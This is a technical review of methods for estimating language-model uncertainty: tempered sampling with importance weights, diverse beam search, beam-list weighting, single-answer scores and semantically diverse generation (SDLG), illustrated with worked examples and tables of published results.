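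For example, suppose a model generates "Canberra" with probability 0.9 and then always stops. It generates "Sydney" with probability 0.1, followed by one of four equally likely endings, such as stopping there or adding "New South Wales". At T = 2, the sampler generates "Canberra" 75% of the time and "Sydney" 25% of the time.

| Answer | p | q | Exact weight | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.900 | 0.7500 | 1.20 | 0.949 |
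| Sydney, with one particular ending | 0.025 | 0.0625 | 0.40 | 0.158 |

A Canberra answer should count three times as much as a Sydney answer, but the shortcut counts it six times as much. In a large sample, the exact weights give Sydney's true share of 10% and an entropy of 0.33 nats. The shortcut gives Sydney 5% and an entropy of 0.21 nats, and drawing more answers doesn't correct this. The shortcut would be exact if the sampler drew whole answers in proportion to p(answer)^(1/T), but generation software applies the temperature one token at a time.

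Using the exact weight takes almost no extra computation. The sampler already computes Z to draw a token, so a researcher only needs to record each chosen token's probability before and after the temperature change. But exact weights become very uneven at high temperatures. With the first-token probabilities in the earlier table, the long-run effective sample size of ten draws is about 9.4 at T = 1.2 and 2.5 at T = 2. If later tokens had the same distribution, the effective sample size at T = 1.2 would fall to about 5 after ten tokens. At T = 2, a single draw would hold nearly all the weight after three tokens.

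### Choosing the temperature at random

The best temperature for multi-sample uncertainty measures varies with the model and the kind of question, so finding it takes a separate search for each combination. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) found that semantic entropy from the Falcon-40B model predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.6 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but at 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, the best temperature on TriviaQA was 1.0.

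Their method avoids the search by using several temperatures for each question. It generates each answer at a temperature drawn from a chosen range, then passes the whole set of answers to any uncertainty measure. In the experiments, each question had five answers, and their temperatures were drawn without replacement from 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. Every question therefore used all five temperatures, and only their order was random.

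Cecere and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 40 billion parameters on four question sets, with 1,000 questions from each set except the smaller SVAMP. One language model grouped the answers by meaning and another marked a separate answer, generated at temperature 0.1, as right or wrong. They compared the method with three ways of fixing a single temperature:

- **Oracle**: the temperature that scores best on the test questions themselves, which nobody could know in advance.
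- **Best on average**: the temperature that does best on other models and other question sets.
- **Random**: one of the five temperatures picked at random, averaged over 100 picks.

Averaged across all the models, question sets and uncertainty measures, Monte Carlo Temperature scored 3.77% below the oracle, compared with 5.34% for the best-on-average temperature and 5.85% for a random one. For semantic entropy alone, the mean AUROC across the twelve reported combinations of model and question set was 0.764 for the oracle, 0.740 for Monte Carlo Temperature, 0.724 for the best-on-average temperature and 0.711 for a random one. Cecere and colleagues describe the method as statistically on a par with the oracle, although one gap reached 0.07 (Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, 0.754 against 0.824).

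These results support mixing temperatures as protection against a bad choice, but they provide little evidence about diverse sampling. None of the five temperatures is above 1, so the answers vary less overall than those from ordinary sampling at temperature 1, which is not among the three baselines. The method also applies no importance weights. In the three-city example, these five temperatures would give long-run shares of about 97%, 2% and 1%. The entropy estimated by counting answers would then be 0.16 nats, less than half of the model's 0.39. The scores can still rank questions well, but they understate how uncertain the model is.

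### How diverse beam search works

Beam search builds answers without drawing anything at random. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, tries extending each of them by every possible token, and keeps the most probable results. The partial answers it keeps are often nearly identical. Ashwin Vijayakumar and colleagues designed diverse beam search to spread them out, originally for tasks such as describing pictures. In its usual form it works like this:

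1. Divide the partial answers into groups.
2. Extend the first group by one token, as in normal beam search.
3. Extend the second group in the same way, but subtract a penalty λ from the log-probability of any token that the first group has just chosen at this position.
4. Continue through the groups, subtracting λ once for every time an earlier group chose the token, and then move to the next position.

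Subtracting λ from a log-probability is the same as dividing the probability by e^λ, which is 1.6 for λ = 0.5 and 7.4 for λ = 2. In the Australian example, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, so Canberra is 13 times as likely as Sydney. Suppose there are five groups with one answer each. With λ = 0.5, the four earlier groups' choices reduce Canberra's probability by a factor of only 7.4 for the fifth group, so all five choose Canberra. With λ = 2, the groups choose Canberra, Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. A small penalty can therefore find answers that are nearly as likely as the top one, but the penalty may need to be large to find the moderately likely answers that ordinary sampling tends to miss.

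The penalty also depends on position. If the first group produces "The capital is Canberra", a second group can produce "It is Canberra" without penalty, because the two sentences never have the same word in the same position. "The capital is Sydney" shares its first three words with the first answer and is penalised for each of them. So when answers are full sentences, the method can favour a rewording over a different answer.

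Diverse beam search is deterministic, so it has no exact importance weights. Fadeeva and colleagues weight each answer by its probability under the model, divided by the total probability of all the answers found. This keeps improbable answers from counting too much, but a meaning may still be weighted by the probability of only one of its wordings. Two beam groups can also return the same answer, which counts twice unless the researcher removes the duplicate.

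### Results from three comparisons

Aichberger and colleagues compared diverse beam search with ordinary sampling on four OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using ten answers per question. They chose the best of five temperatures (0.25 to 2.0) and the best of three penalties (0.2 to 1.0) for each question set, so the "ordinary" sample was not always at temperature 1. An answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, was at least 0.5. These are the AUROCs of semantic entropy, averaged over the four models:

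| Question set | Typical answer | Sampling at the best temperature | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | whole sentence | 0.847 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | short to medium | 0.758 | 0.711 |
| TriviaQA | a few words | 0.824 | 0.827 |

Diverse beam search does worse as the answers get longer, which fits the idea that it varies the wording rather than the meaning. This evidence is limited because the three datasets differ in more than answer length. The gap on CoQA also depends on how answers are marked. When only exact matches counted as correct, the two methods were within about 0.003 of each other on every model. On TruthfulQA the gap remained.

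Park and Cho used 16 answers per question, a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and a fixed penalty of 0.5. They also tested a temperature of 2. AmbigQA is a set of ambiguous questions.

| Question set | Model | T = 1 | T = 2 | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | OPT-6.7B | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CoQA | OPT-13B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| CoQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | OPT-6.7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
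| TriviaQA | OPT-13B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AmbigQA | OPT-13B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | OPT-6.7B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | OPT-13B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

T = 2 scored higher than T = 1 in six of these eleven cases and lower in three, and the averages are nearly equal, at 0.717 and 0.718. T = 2 also scored higher on all four question sets with LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, though temperature works differently there. Diverse beam search scored higher than T = 1 in nine of the eleven cases and averaged 0.745. Most of the differences are small compared with the spread between subsamples of 200 questions, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.11. Park and Cho say they applied the same weighted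 estimator to every method, but they don't explain what q would be for diverse beam search.

The two papers seem to disagree about CoQA, where diverse beam search scored below sampling in one and above it in the other. Most of the disagreement comes from the sampling baseline. Both papers used a threshold of 0.3, and diverse beam search on OPT-6.7B scored 0.731 in Aichberger and colleagues' tests and 0.68 in Park and Cho's. Sampling scored 0.768 at its best temperature in the first paper and 0.59 at T = 1 in the second. The papers also used different estimators and selected different questions, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

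Fadeeva and colleagues tried six temperatures on 500 questions from each of two sets. Their main score, Dissimilarity, is the average difference in meaning between the answer being judged and ten other answers, as measured by an entailment model. They gave each answer the shortcut weight described above. The table gives the PRR.

| Model and question set | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
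| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.703 | 0.734 | 0.742 | 0.733 | 0.718 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 3 4B, CoQA | 0.455 | 0.468 | 0.465 | 0.435 | 0.406 | 0.372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.561 | 0.588 | 0.599 | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.569 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CoQA | 0.451 | 0.418 | 0.431 | 0.391 | 0.397 | 0.304 |

Temperatures of 1.5 and above were worse than 1.0 in every row. Eccentricity, a score that compares all the answers with one another and measures how far the judged answer lies from their centre, changed little. For Gemma on TriviaQA it was 0.689 at T = 1 and 0.690 at T = 1.7, and the changes on the other sets were also small. The hotter samples therefore still contained useful information about errors. Some of the fall in Dissimilarity may come from the missing Z terms, since the paper did not test the exact weights.

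Diverse beam search also improved one measure and worsened the other. Fadeeva and colleagues tested eight settings on each of the four combinations, with two or five groups and penalties from 0.5 to 2.0. Dissimilarity scored higher than at T = 1 in 29 of the 32 tests, but Eccentricity scored lower in all 32. For Llama on TriviaQA, Eccentricity fell below zero, which is worse than random rejection. Plain beam search, which has no penalty, did better than diverse beam search in most of these tests. So where diverse beam search improved on ordinary sampling, the improvement probably came from the beam search rather than the penalty on repeated words.

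### Whether varying the words is enough

Aichberger and colleagues concluded that the variety produced by higher temperatures or diverse beam search is insufficient for estimating uncertainty, and Park and Cho agreed that neither fully explores the range of meanings. Both papers introduced methods that take meaning into account, and those methods scored higher in most of their tests. The results above support a weaker claim, because varying the words sometimes helps a good deal and sometimes does harm. Setting T = 2 raised the AUROC of OPT-6.7B on CoQA from 0.59 to 0.69 but lowered that of Llama 3 on AmbigQA from 0.70 to 0.55. These experiments give no way to predict which will happen on a new model or question set.

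All three comparisons measured how well the scores predict errors. None tested whether a tempered sample with exact weights estimates the model's true semantic entropy more accurately than an ordinary sample of the same size. The calculations for a single token suggest that a temperature slightly above 1 could improve the estimate when answers are short, and that T = 2 would rarely be worth the loss in effective sample size. Testing this would require a large ordinary sample as a reference, like the 100 answers per question that McCabe and colleagues used.

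## Listing the most probable answers with beam search

When a model's token probabilities are available, software can search for its most probable answers, list each one once and weight it by its probability. Fadeeva and colleagues found that doing this with plain beam search improved nearly all the average scores they reported. The list always leaves out some of the model's probability, so the method replaces random sampling error with a fixed error.

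### Repeated answers

Fadeeva and colleagues used ordinary sampling to draw ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. They counted an answer as redundant if it repeated an earlier one. Between 30% and 50% of answers were redundant when the model's answer was two to four tokens long, and about 17% when it was eight tokens or longer.

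Repeated answers are useful in ordinary sampling because seven Canberras in ten draws are evidence that Canberra's probability is about 0.7. But if the token probabilities are available, multiplying them gives the probability of a particular wording from a single copy. Further copies then add no information, although each takes another run of the model.

### How beam search builds the list

At each step, beam search extends every partial answer by every possible token and keeps the M most probable results, where M is the search width. The final M answers form the list. No sequence of tokens can appear twice, because each extension of a partial answer adds a different token, and partial answers that differ stay different whatever follows. The same text can appear twice, however, probably because there is often more than one way to split a text into tokens. In one of the paper's examples, about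 an actor in the *Santa Clause* films, "Tim Allen" is listed with a probability of 0.318 and again with 0.007. Different wordings of the same meaning are also listed separately.

Beam search can also miss a very probable answer. Suppose a model answers a question with a first name and a surname. It gives "John" a probability of 0.5, followed by one of five equally likely surnames, and "Mary" 0.3, followed by one of two equally likely surnames. It gives "Percy" 0.2, always followed by "Shelley". A search of width 2 drops "Percy" after the first token and returns the two "Mary" answers, at 0.15 each. It misses "Percy Shelley", the most probable full answer at 0.2, which a search of width 3 would have found.

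### Weighting each answer by its share

As with diverse beam search, Fadeeva and colleagues weight each listed answer by its share of the listed probability:

weight of answer i = p(answer i) / (p(answer 1) + … + p(answer M)).

The weights are then used to compute Dissimilarity, the score that compares the judged answer with the others. The similarity s of two answers, between 0 and 1, comes from the DeBERTa entailment model. The true Dissimilarity is the average of 1 − s over all the answers the language model might give, and the beam estimate is the weighted average of 1 − s over the list.

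In the Australian example, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. If different cities have a similarity of zero, the true Dissimilarity of the answer Canberra is 0.10. Beam search of width 3 gives exactly 0.10 every time, while the estimate from ten ordinary draws is 0 in 35% of runs and 0.2 or more in 26%. The Dissimilarity of the answer Sydney would be 0.93. Semantic entropy is 0.39 nats for both answers, because it measures uncertainty about the question regardless of which answer the user received. Fadeeva and colleagues say this is why Dissimilarity detects errors better than semantic entropy.

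Dividing by the total probability of the listed answers amounts to assuming that the unlisted answers are like the listed ones, which can be a large assumption. In the Tim Allen example, the ten listed sequences hold only 40% of the model's probability, so normalising raises the weight of the first from 0.318 to 0.80.

### When the list is more accurate than a sample

Fadeeva and colleagues prove a condition under which the beam estimate has a smaller error than ordinary sampling. Let m be the total probability of the M listed answers, and let d_in and d_out be the average dissimilarity of the listed and unlisted answers from the answer being judged. The true value is then

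U = m × d_in + (1 − m) × d_out.

The beam estimate is d_in, so its squared error is (1 − m)² (d_in − d_out)². This error is the same on every run. The average of M ordinary draws is correct in the long run, and its expected squared error is σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of the dissimilarity over the model's answers. Taking square roots, the list is more accurate whenever

(1 − m) × |d_in − d_out| < σ / √M.

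Neither d_out nor σ is known in practice, so the paper also gives a condition that uses m alone:

m > 1 − 1/(2√M),

which is 0.842 for ten answers. The argument is that dissimilarities lie between 0 and 1, so |d_in − d_out| is at most 1 and σ is at most 1/2.

This last step is mistaken because it requires σ ≥ 1/2, but the bound is σ ≤ 1/2. Suppose the listed answers hold 0.9 of the probability and all agree with the judged answer, while all the unlisted ones disagree with it. The true Dissimilarity is 0.1 and the beam estimate is 0, so the squared error is 0.010. Ten ordinary draws have an expected squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 / 10, or 0.009. The beam estimate is therefore slightly less accurate, even though the listed probability of 0.9 is well above 0.842. This could happen when rewordings of one answer fill the list.

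A slightly higher threshold does hold in every case. The variance σ² includes the difference between the listed and unlisted groups, so it is at least m(1 − m)(d_in − d_out)². Putting this into the first condition gives

m > M / (M + 1),

or 0.909 for ten answers. In the worst case, where all the answers within each group are equally dissimilar, the two methods tie exactly at this value, so no lower threshold would be safe.

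For 22.7% of TriviaQA questions, the ten listed answers together held more than 0.842 of Gemma's probability. This share of questions was 40.9% where answers were shortest, at about two tokens, and 2.2% where they had six tokens or more. Fadeeva and colleagues do not report the share of questions above 0.909, but it cannot be more than 22.7%.

The list can still be more accurate on the other questions, because the thresholds assume the largest possible difference between listed and unlisted answers. If the list holds 0.64 of the probability and σ is 0.5, the list is more accurate when the two groups' average dissimilarities differ by less than 0.44. Fadeeva and colleagues infer that the difference is usually modest, since beam search did better in their experiments. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured how well the scores rank answers, not how close they are to the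 true Dissimilarity.

Listing some answers and drawing the rest at random can also remove the fixed error. Fadeeva and colleagues tried weighting B listed answers by their own probabilities, drawing the other M − B from the unlisted answers, and dividing the remaining probability equally among the draws. This estimate is correct on average if the unlisted answers are drawn in proportion to the model's probabilities. Its squared error is then (1 − m)² times the variance among the unlisted answers, divided by M − B, where m is the total probability of the listed answers. That variance is at most σ²/(1 − m), so the mixture is sure to be more accurate than M ordinary draws when m is greater than B/M. With five answers listed and five drawn, this threshold is one half.

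In a test on two models and two question sets, this five-and-five mixture gave Dissimilarity a higher PRR than ordinary sampling in all four combinations, but a lower PRR than plain beam search in three. Other values of B sometimes did better than plain beam search, but no value was consistently best.

### Two questions where the score changes

One TriviaQA question asks what illness killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier. Gemma's answer, choosing the most probable token at each step, was "breasts cancer". Seven of ten ordinary draws were "cancer" or "breast cancer", and none was "tuberculosis". The beam list gave these probabilities:

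| Listed answer | Probability | Share of the listed probability |
|---|---|---|
| cancer | 0.228 | 0.36 |
| tuberculosis | 0.154 | 0.24 |
| breast cancer | 0.089 | 0.14 |
| lung cancer | 0.041 | 0.06 |
| pneumonia | 0.039 | 0.06 |
| five others | 0.089 | 0.14 |

An answer with a probability of 0.154 is absent from ten random samples about 19% of the time. Including tuberculosis and giving the two cancer answers less weight raised the Dissimilarity from 0.330 to 0.533. Ferrier died of breast cancer, so the higher score makes a correct answer look more doubtful. It may still describe Gemma's uncertainty better, because the model gave considerable probability to other illnesses.

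Using the list lowered Dissimilarity from 0.634 to 0.561 on a question about the number of Beethoven's *Pastoral* symphony, which Gemma correctly answered with "6". Two of the ten ordinary draws were "seventh", although "seventh" and "7" together have only 6% of the listed probability. So the list can correct a sample that contains too many alternatives as well as one that contains too few.

Even 0.561 is much too high for this question. "Sixth", "6", "6th" and "six" together have 79% of the listed probability, so an entailment model that treated them all as the same answer would give a Dissimilarity of about 0.21. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from how the entailment model compares meanings, which a better list of answers can't fix.

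### Results on six question sets

The main experiments covered TriviaQA and Web Questions, where the model answers from memory; CoQA and HotpotQA, where it is given a passage first; and two multiple-choice sets, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. Fadeeva and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, each in a base version and an instruct version, which is trained to follow instructions. Each method judged the greedy answer, made by taking the most probable token at each step, and the methods that need several answers used ten. A separate model, AlignScore, graded the greedy answer against the reference answer.

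The table gives the PRR averaged over the six question sets. "Sequence probability" is the negative log-probability of the greedy answer, which can be computed without generating any other answers.

| Model | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy, ordinary sampling | Dissimilarity, ordinary sampling | Dissimilarity, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.505 | 0.543 |
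| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.344 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 0.471 | 0.401 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruct | 0.292 | 0.293 | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B base | 0.376 | 0.319 | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B instruct | 0.289 | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.355 |
| Average | 0.364 | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.449 |

Beam search raised the average for every model, though by only 0.001 for Qwen base. Counting the paper's four other scores based on comparing answers, beam search raised 29 of the 30 averages and left one unchanged to three decimal places. Many of the gains are about as large as the reported margins of error, so their consistency is better evidence than any single gain.

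The results for individual question sets are less uniform. Dissimilarity improved in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. On TriviaQA, it fell from 0.549 to 0.413 for Gemma instruct, a larger change than any of the average gains. For the same model, it rose from 0.068 to 0.273 on HotpotQA and from 0.024 to 0.218 on CommonsenseQA.

Semantic entropy also improved with beam search, from an average PRR of 0.401 to 0.472 for Gemma base. Some of the improvement may come from a change of formula. For the ordinary sample, the paper used the original estimator of Kuhn and colleagues, which counts each cluster once, but for the beam list it weighted the clusters by probability.

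The advantage of beam search depends on answer length. Fadeeva and colleagues divided the TriviaQA and CoQA questions into five groups by the length of Gemma base's answer. Beam search was clearly better for short answers, but the difference became negligible at about seven tokens. Longer answers produce fewer duplicates, so beam search gains less by avoiding them, and ten sequences cover less of the model's probability. None of the experiments allowed answers longer than 20 tokens, so they don't support using the method on paragraphs.

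For short answers, the list can be small. In tests on TriviaQA with three base models, PRR stopped improving at about five beams, and on ARC-Challenge it levelled off at two. A single beam is useless because beam search of width 1 returns the greedy answer, so the score would compare that answer with itself.

Fadeeva and colleagues say the uncertainty estimate takes almost no extra computation, but this holds only for systems that already use beam search to produce their answers. Other systems would have to generate the ten beams separately, just as they would ten samples. When Fadeeva and colleagues evaluated the top beam search answer instead of the greedy answer, beam search still gave a higher average Dissimilarity PRR than sampling for five of the six models.

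### Equal weights

In a further test, any listed answer with a probability below a minimum, ε, was weighted as if its probability were ε. Setting ε to 0 keeps the probability weights, and setting it to 1 gives all ten answers the same weight. The table shows the PRR of Dissimilarity on 500 questions from each set.

| Model and question set | Probability weights | ε = 0.05 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
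| Gemma 3 4B base, TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 3 4B base, CoQA | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.657 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, CoQA | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.470 |

Equal weights were clearly better for Llama on TriviaQA and worse in the other three rows. Across all three scores in the test, they were better in five of twelve comparisons. Fadeeva and colleagues concluded that the best ε has to be found case by case.

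Like any unweighted diverse sample, a list with equal weights does not estimate the model's own uncertainty. The Dissimilarity of Canberra in the three-city example becomes 0.67 instead of 0.10, because the score depends only on how many of the listed answers differ from the judged one. The score can still help detect errors if the list tends to contain mostly rewordings of the judged answer when that answer is correct, and mostly different answers when it is wrong.

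### Whether one answer is enough

An alternative that takes much less computation uses only the probability of the most likely answer. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue that this measure is as principled as entropy. All three also worked on the earlier paper about semantically diverse generation.

The argument starts from scoring rules, which grade a probability forecast against what happens. The logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −ln p when an outcome with forecast probability p occurs, and the average penalty under the model's own distribution is the entropy. The zero-one rule gives a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the one the forecast made most likely, and 1 otherwise. Its average penalty under the same distribution is 1 − p(most likely answer), so estimating it requires only the most likely answer.

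Finding the most probable sequence exactly would take an impossibly large search, so the G-NLL score uses the greedy answer as an approximation. G-NLL is the negative log-probability of that answer. It is 0.105 for the Australian question if "Canberra" has probability 0.90. In simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and sequences of four, greedy search usually came close to the true maximum, while entropy estimates from small samples varied widely.

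They then tested G-NLL on trivia questions, arithmetic problems and Google searches, using six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the five entropy measures that used ten samples. G-NLL was best in 13 of 18 settings. The exceptions were all three settings with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, and full-sentence answers with both 7-billion-parameter models. Finding a more probable answer with beam search improved the score only slightly.

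Sequence probability in the experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues is the same quantity, so the two papers can be compared. They agree that one answer's probability can do about as well as semantic entropy. The averages in the table of main results are 0.364 and 0.350, although semantic entropy was slightly ahead for four of the six models. But the paper on G-NLL did not test Dissimilarity or any similar score, and these did considerably better. For Gemma base, Fadeeva and colleagues also reported the average AUROC:

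| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ordinary sampling | 0.736 |
| Sequence probability | 0.763 |
| Dissimilarity, ordinary sampling | 0.836 |
| Dissimilarity, beam search | 0.848 |

The evidence therefore supports using a single answer instead of semantic entropy when compute is limited, but it does not support the claim that other answers add nothing useful. The probability of a single answer also does not account for meaning, as Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge. If a model splits a probability of 0.90 for Canberra equally between two wordings, G-NLL rises from 0.105 to 0.80, even though the total probability of Canberra is unchanged.

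CoCoA, an existing method that Fadeeva and colleagues adapted to beam search, combines the two kinds of score by multiplying the negative log-probability of the judged answer by its Dissimilarity. With beam search, CoCoA's PRR averaged 0.455 over the six models, slightly above the 0.449 for Dissimilarity alone. The combination helped most with Gemma instruct, where its PRR was 0.345, compared with 0.252 for Dissimilarity and 0.292 for sequence probability.

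## Replacing the words that carry the meaning

Higher temperatures, penalties on repeated words and beam search all change which tokens an answer contains without regard to their meaning. Semantically Diverse Language Generation (SDLG) starts from one finished answer and uses an entailment model to find the words whose replacement would most change the answer's meaning. It replaces one of them, and the language model writes the rest. *How Many Opinions Does Your LLM Have?* (Aichberger et al., 2024) presented an early form at a workshop. A preprint with the full method followed the same year, and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (Aichberger, Schweighofer et al., 2025) is the conference version.

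### Scoring every possible swap

Aichberger and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "Who proposed the theory of relativity?" Suppose the language model's first answer is "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity". The software gives the entailment model this sentence as both texts of a pair. A sentence follows from itself, so the entailment model assigns a low probability to "contradiction". The loss L is the negative logarithm of that probability, so any change that made the two texts contradict each other would lower L.

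The entailment model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient of L describes how L would respond to a small change in each of those numbers, and a single backward pass through the entailment model gives the gradient for every token. SDLG then computes three scores, where zᵢ is the embedding of token i in the answer, zⱼ is the embedding of a possible replacement j, and ∇ᵢL is the gradient at token i:

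- **Attribution**, Aᵢ = ‖zᵢ ⊙ ∇ᵢL‖. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number, and the bars mean the length of the result. The score is high for tokens that strongly affect whether the texts contradict each other.
- **Substitution**, Sᵢⱼ = sim(zᵢ − zⱼ, ∇ᵢL), where sim is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree. L rises along the gradient, and the swap moves the embedding by zⱼ − zᵢ. L therefore falls when the opposite, zᵢ − zⱼ, points along the gradient. A high score means that the swap pushes the sentence toward contradiction.
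- **Importance**, Iᵢⱼ = p(token j | the question and the tokens before i). This is the language model's own probability for the replacement, and it favours swaps that the model might have made itself.

The dot product worked about as well as cosine similarity for the substitution score. It can be read as a linear estimate of how much the swap would lower L. The estimate can be poor because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a word is a large one.

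SDLG averages the three scores and ranks every pair of a token and a replacement. It considers only tokens that begin a word and ignores replacements with a probability below 0.001. The scores in this table are invented to show how the ranking works:

| Swap | Attribution | Substitution | Importance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein → Schweitzer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Albert → Isaac | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
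| proposed → developed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| relativity → evolution | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0002 | excluded |

"Developed" is by far the most probable replacement but hardly changes the meaning, so it ranks below "Schweitzer". "Evolution" would also have averaged 0.57 without the cut-off, because lowering a probability from 0.02 to 0.0002 barely changes the average. If the software averages raw probabilities, as in this table, the cut-off does more than the importance score to keep out very unlikely words. Aichberger and colleagues found that changing the weights of the three scores had little effect on their results.

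### Finishing the sentence

The software keeps the words before the swap, inserts the replacement and discards the rest of the original answer. The language model then continues from "Albert Schweitzer" by ordinary sampling. For the next alternative, the software returns to the first answer and makes the second-ranked swap. A set of ten answers consists of the first answer and nine alternatives, each made with a swap from the same ranking.

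The continuation determines whether the swap produces a new meaning. The model might write "Albert Schweitzer proposed the theory of relativity", which contradicts the first answer, or "Albert Schweitzer didn't, but Albert Einstein did", which supports it. Aichberger and colleagues compare this step to a stress test because the model can return to its original answer.

An example from TruthfulQA shows how SDLG differs from ordinary sampling. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the model first answered July 4, 1776, which counts as wrong. Five ordinary draws all gave the same date. The five SDLG alternatives gave August 2, July 2, July 8, July 9 and September 17.

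Correct answers can produce just as much variety. When the model was asked what happens if you walk into a wardrobe, it correctly answered that you walk into a wardrobe. SDLG's alternatives were that you walk into another room, that you walk into a bedroom, and that you probably arrive in Narnia. A model forced to begin a sentence differently may complete it with a claim it would otherwise almost never make. The uncertainty score therefore has to account for how unlikely each forced beginning was.

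### The weight of a swapped answer

The importance weight p/q is meant to correct for the forced beginning. To generate "Albert Schweitzer proposed the theory of relativity" by itself, the model would have to choose "Albert", then "Schweitzer", then the rest:

p = p(Albert) × p(Schweitzer | Albert) × p(rest | Albert Schweitzer).

SDLG also takes the first and last parts from the model, but it inserts "Schweitzer" with certainty:

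q = p(Albert) × 1 × p(rest | Albert Schweitzer).

The first and last factors cancel, so the Schweitzer answer's weight p/q is p(Schweitzer | Albert), the probability of the swapped-in token, which might be 0.02. The first answer contains no forced token, so its weight is 1. The two answers then have shares of 0.98 and 0.02 and an entropy of 0.10 nats. Counting them equally would give 0.69 nats.

The weight also covers every way the model might have finished the sentence. If Sydney's first token has a probability of 0.07, the weight is 0.07 whether the model writes "Sydney" or "Sydney, New South Wales". A beam list, by contrast, gives each wording only its own probability.

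In the Australian example, Canberra is the first answer and Sydney and Melbourne are the swaps, with weights of 1, 0.07 and 0.03. Dividing by their sum gives shares of 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03 and an entropy of 0.36 nats. This is slightly below the true 0.39 because Canberra's weight is 1 instead of 0.90. The error is larger when the model is less certain. If the three answers have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the weights are 1, 0.33 and 0.33, and the entropy is 0.95 nats instead of 1.10.

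### Assumptions behind the weight

The simple weight depends on a simplified q. The same answer can arise by swapping words in many different first answers, so the full formula adds up all of these routes:

q(answer) = Σ p(first answer) × p(answer | first answer).

To reduce this sum to the expression above, Aichberger and colleagues assume that the position of the swap depends only on the words up to and including the replacement, so the ranking would have selected the same position whatever followed in the first answer. They call this a strong assumption that needs further investigation. There is good reason to doubt it, because the software computes the gradient from the whole sentence and a different ending can therefore change the ranking.

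The derivation also treats the first answer as a random draw from the model, but in the experiments that answer came from a beam search with five beams, and every alternative started from it. To see why this matters, suppose some invented probabilities for the Declaration example. The model chooses July with probability 0.6, August with 0.3 and September with 0.1. After "July" it chooses 4 with probability 0.7, 2 with 0.2 and 8 with 0.1, while August and September each have only one possible day.

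| Answer | True probability | SDLG weight | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 4 (first answer) | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| August 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| July 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| September 17 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| July 8 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

August 2 is 2.5 times as probable as July 2, but its weight is only 1.5 times as large, because the weight for July 2 is the probability of "2" after "July" and leaves out the 0.6 probability of "July". If every alternative came from a new random first answer, only 60% of those answers would contain "July", and the omission would average out. With a single first answer it never averages out, and the estimated entropy is 1.20 nats, compared with a true value of 1.38.

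Multiplying each weight by the probability of the words kept before the swap would correct this. The weights for July 2 and July 8 would become 0.12 and 0.06, and the first answer would get the remaining 0.42. The language model already computes these probabilities, so the correction would take almost no extra computation. It would be exact here because the swaps include every other answer. In general, the first answer's weight would also include the probability of any other answers that no swap reached.

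Choosing swaps deterministically is also a problem, because a sampler that always inserts "August" can never produce an answer without it, so its sample gives no information about the rest of the model's distribution. Nine swaps produce nine branches with one continuation each. If the model would return to Einstein in half of its continuations from "Albert Schweitzer", a single continuation would count the whole branch as either Einstein or someone else.

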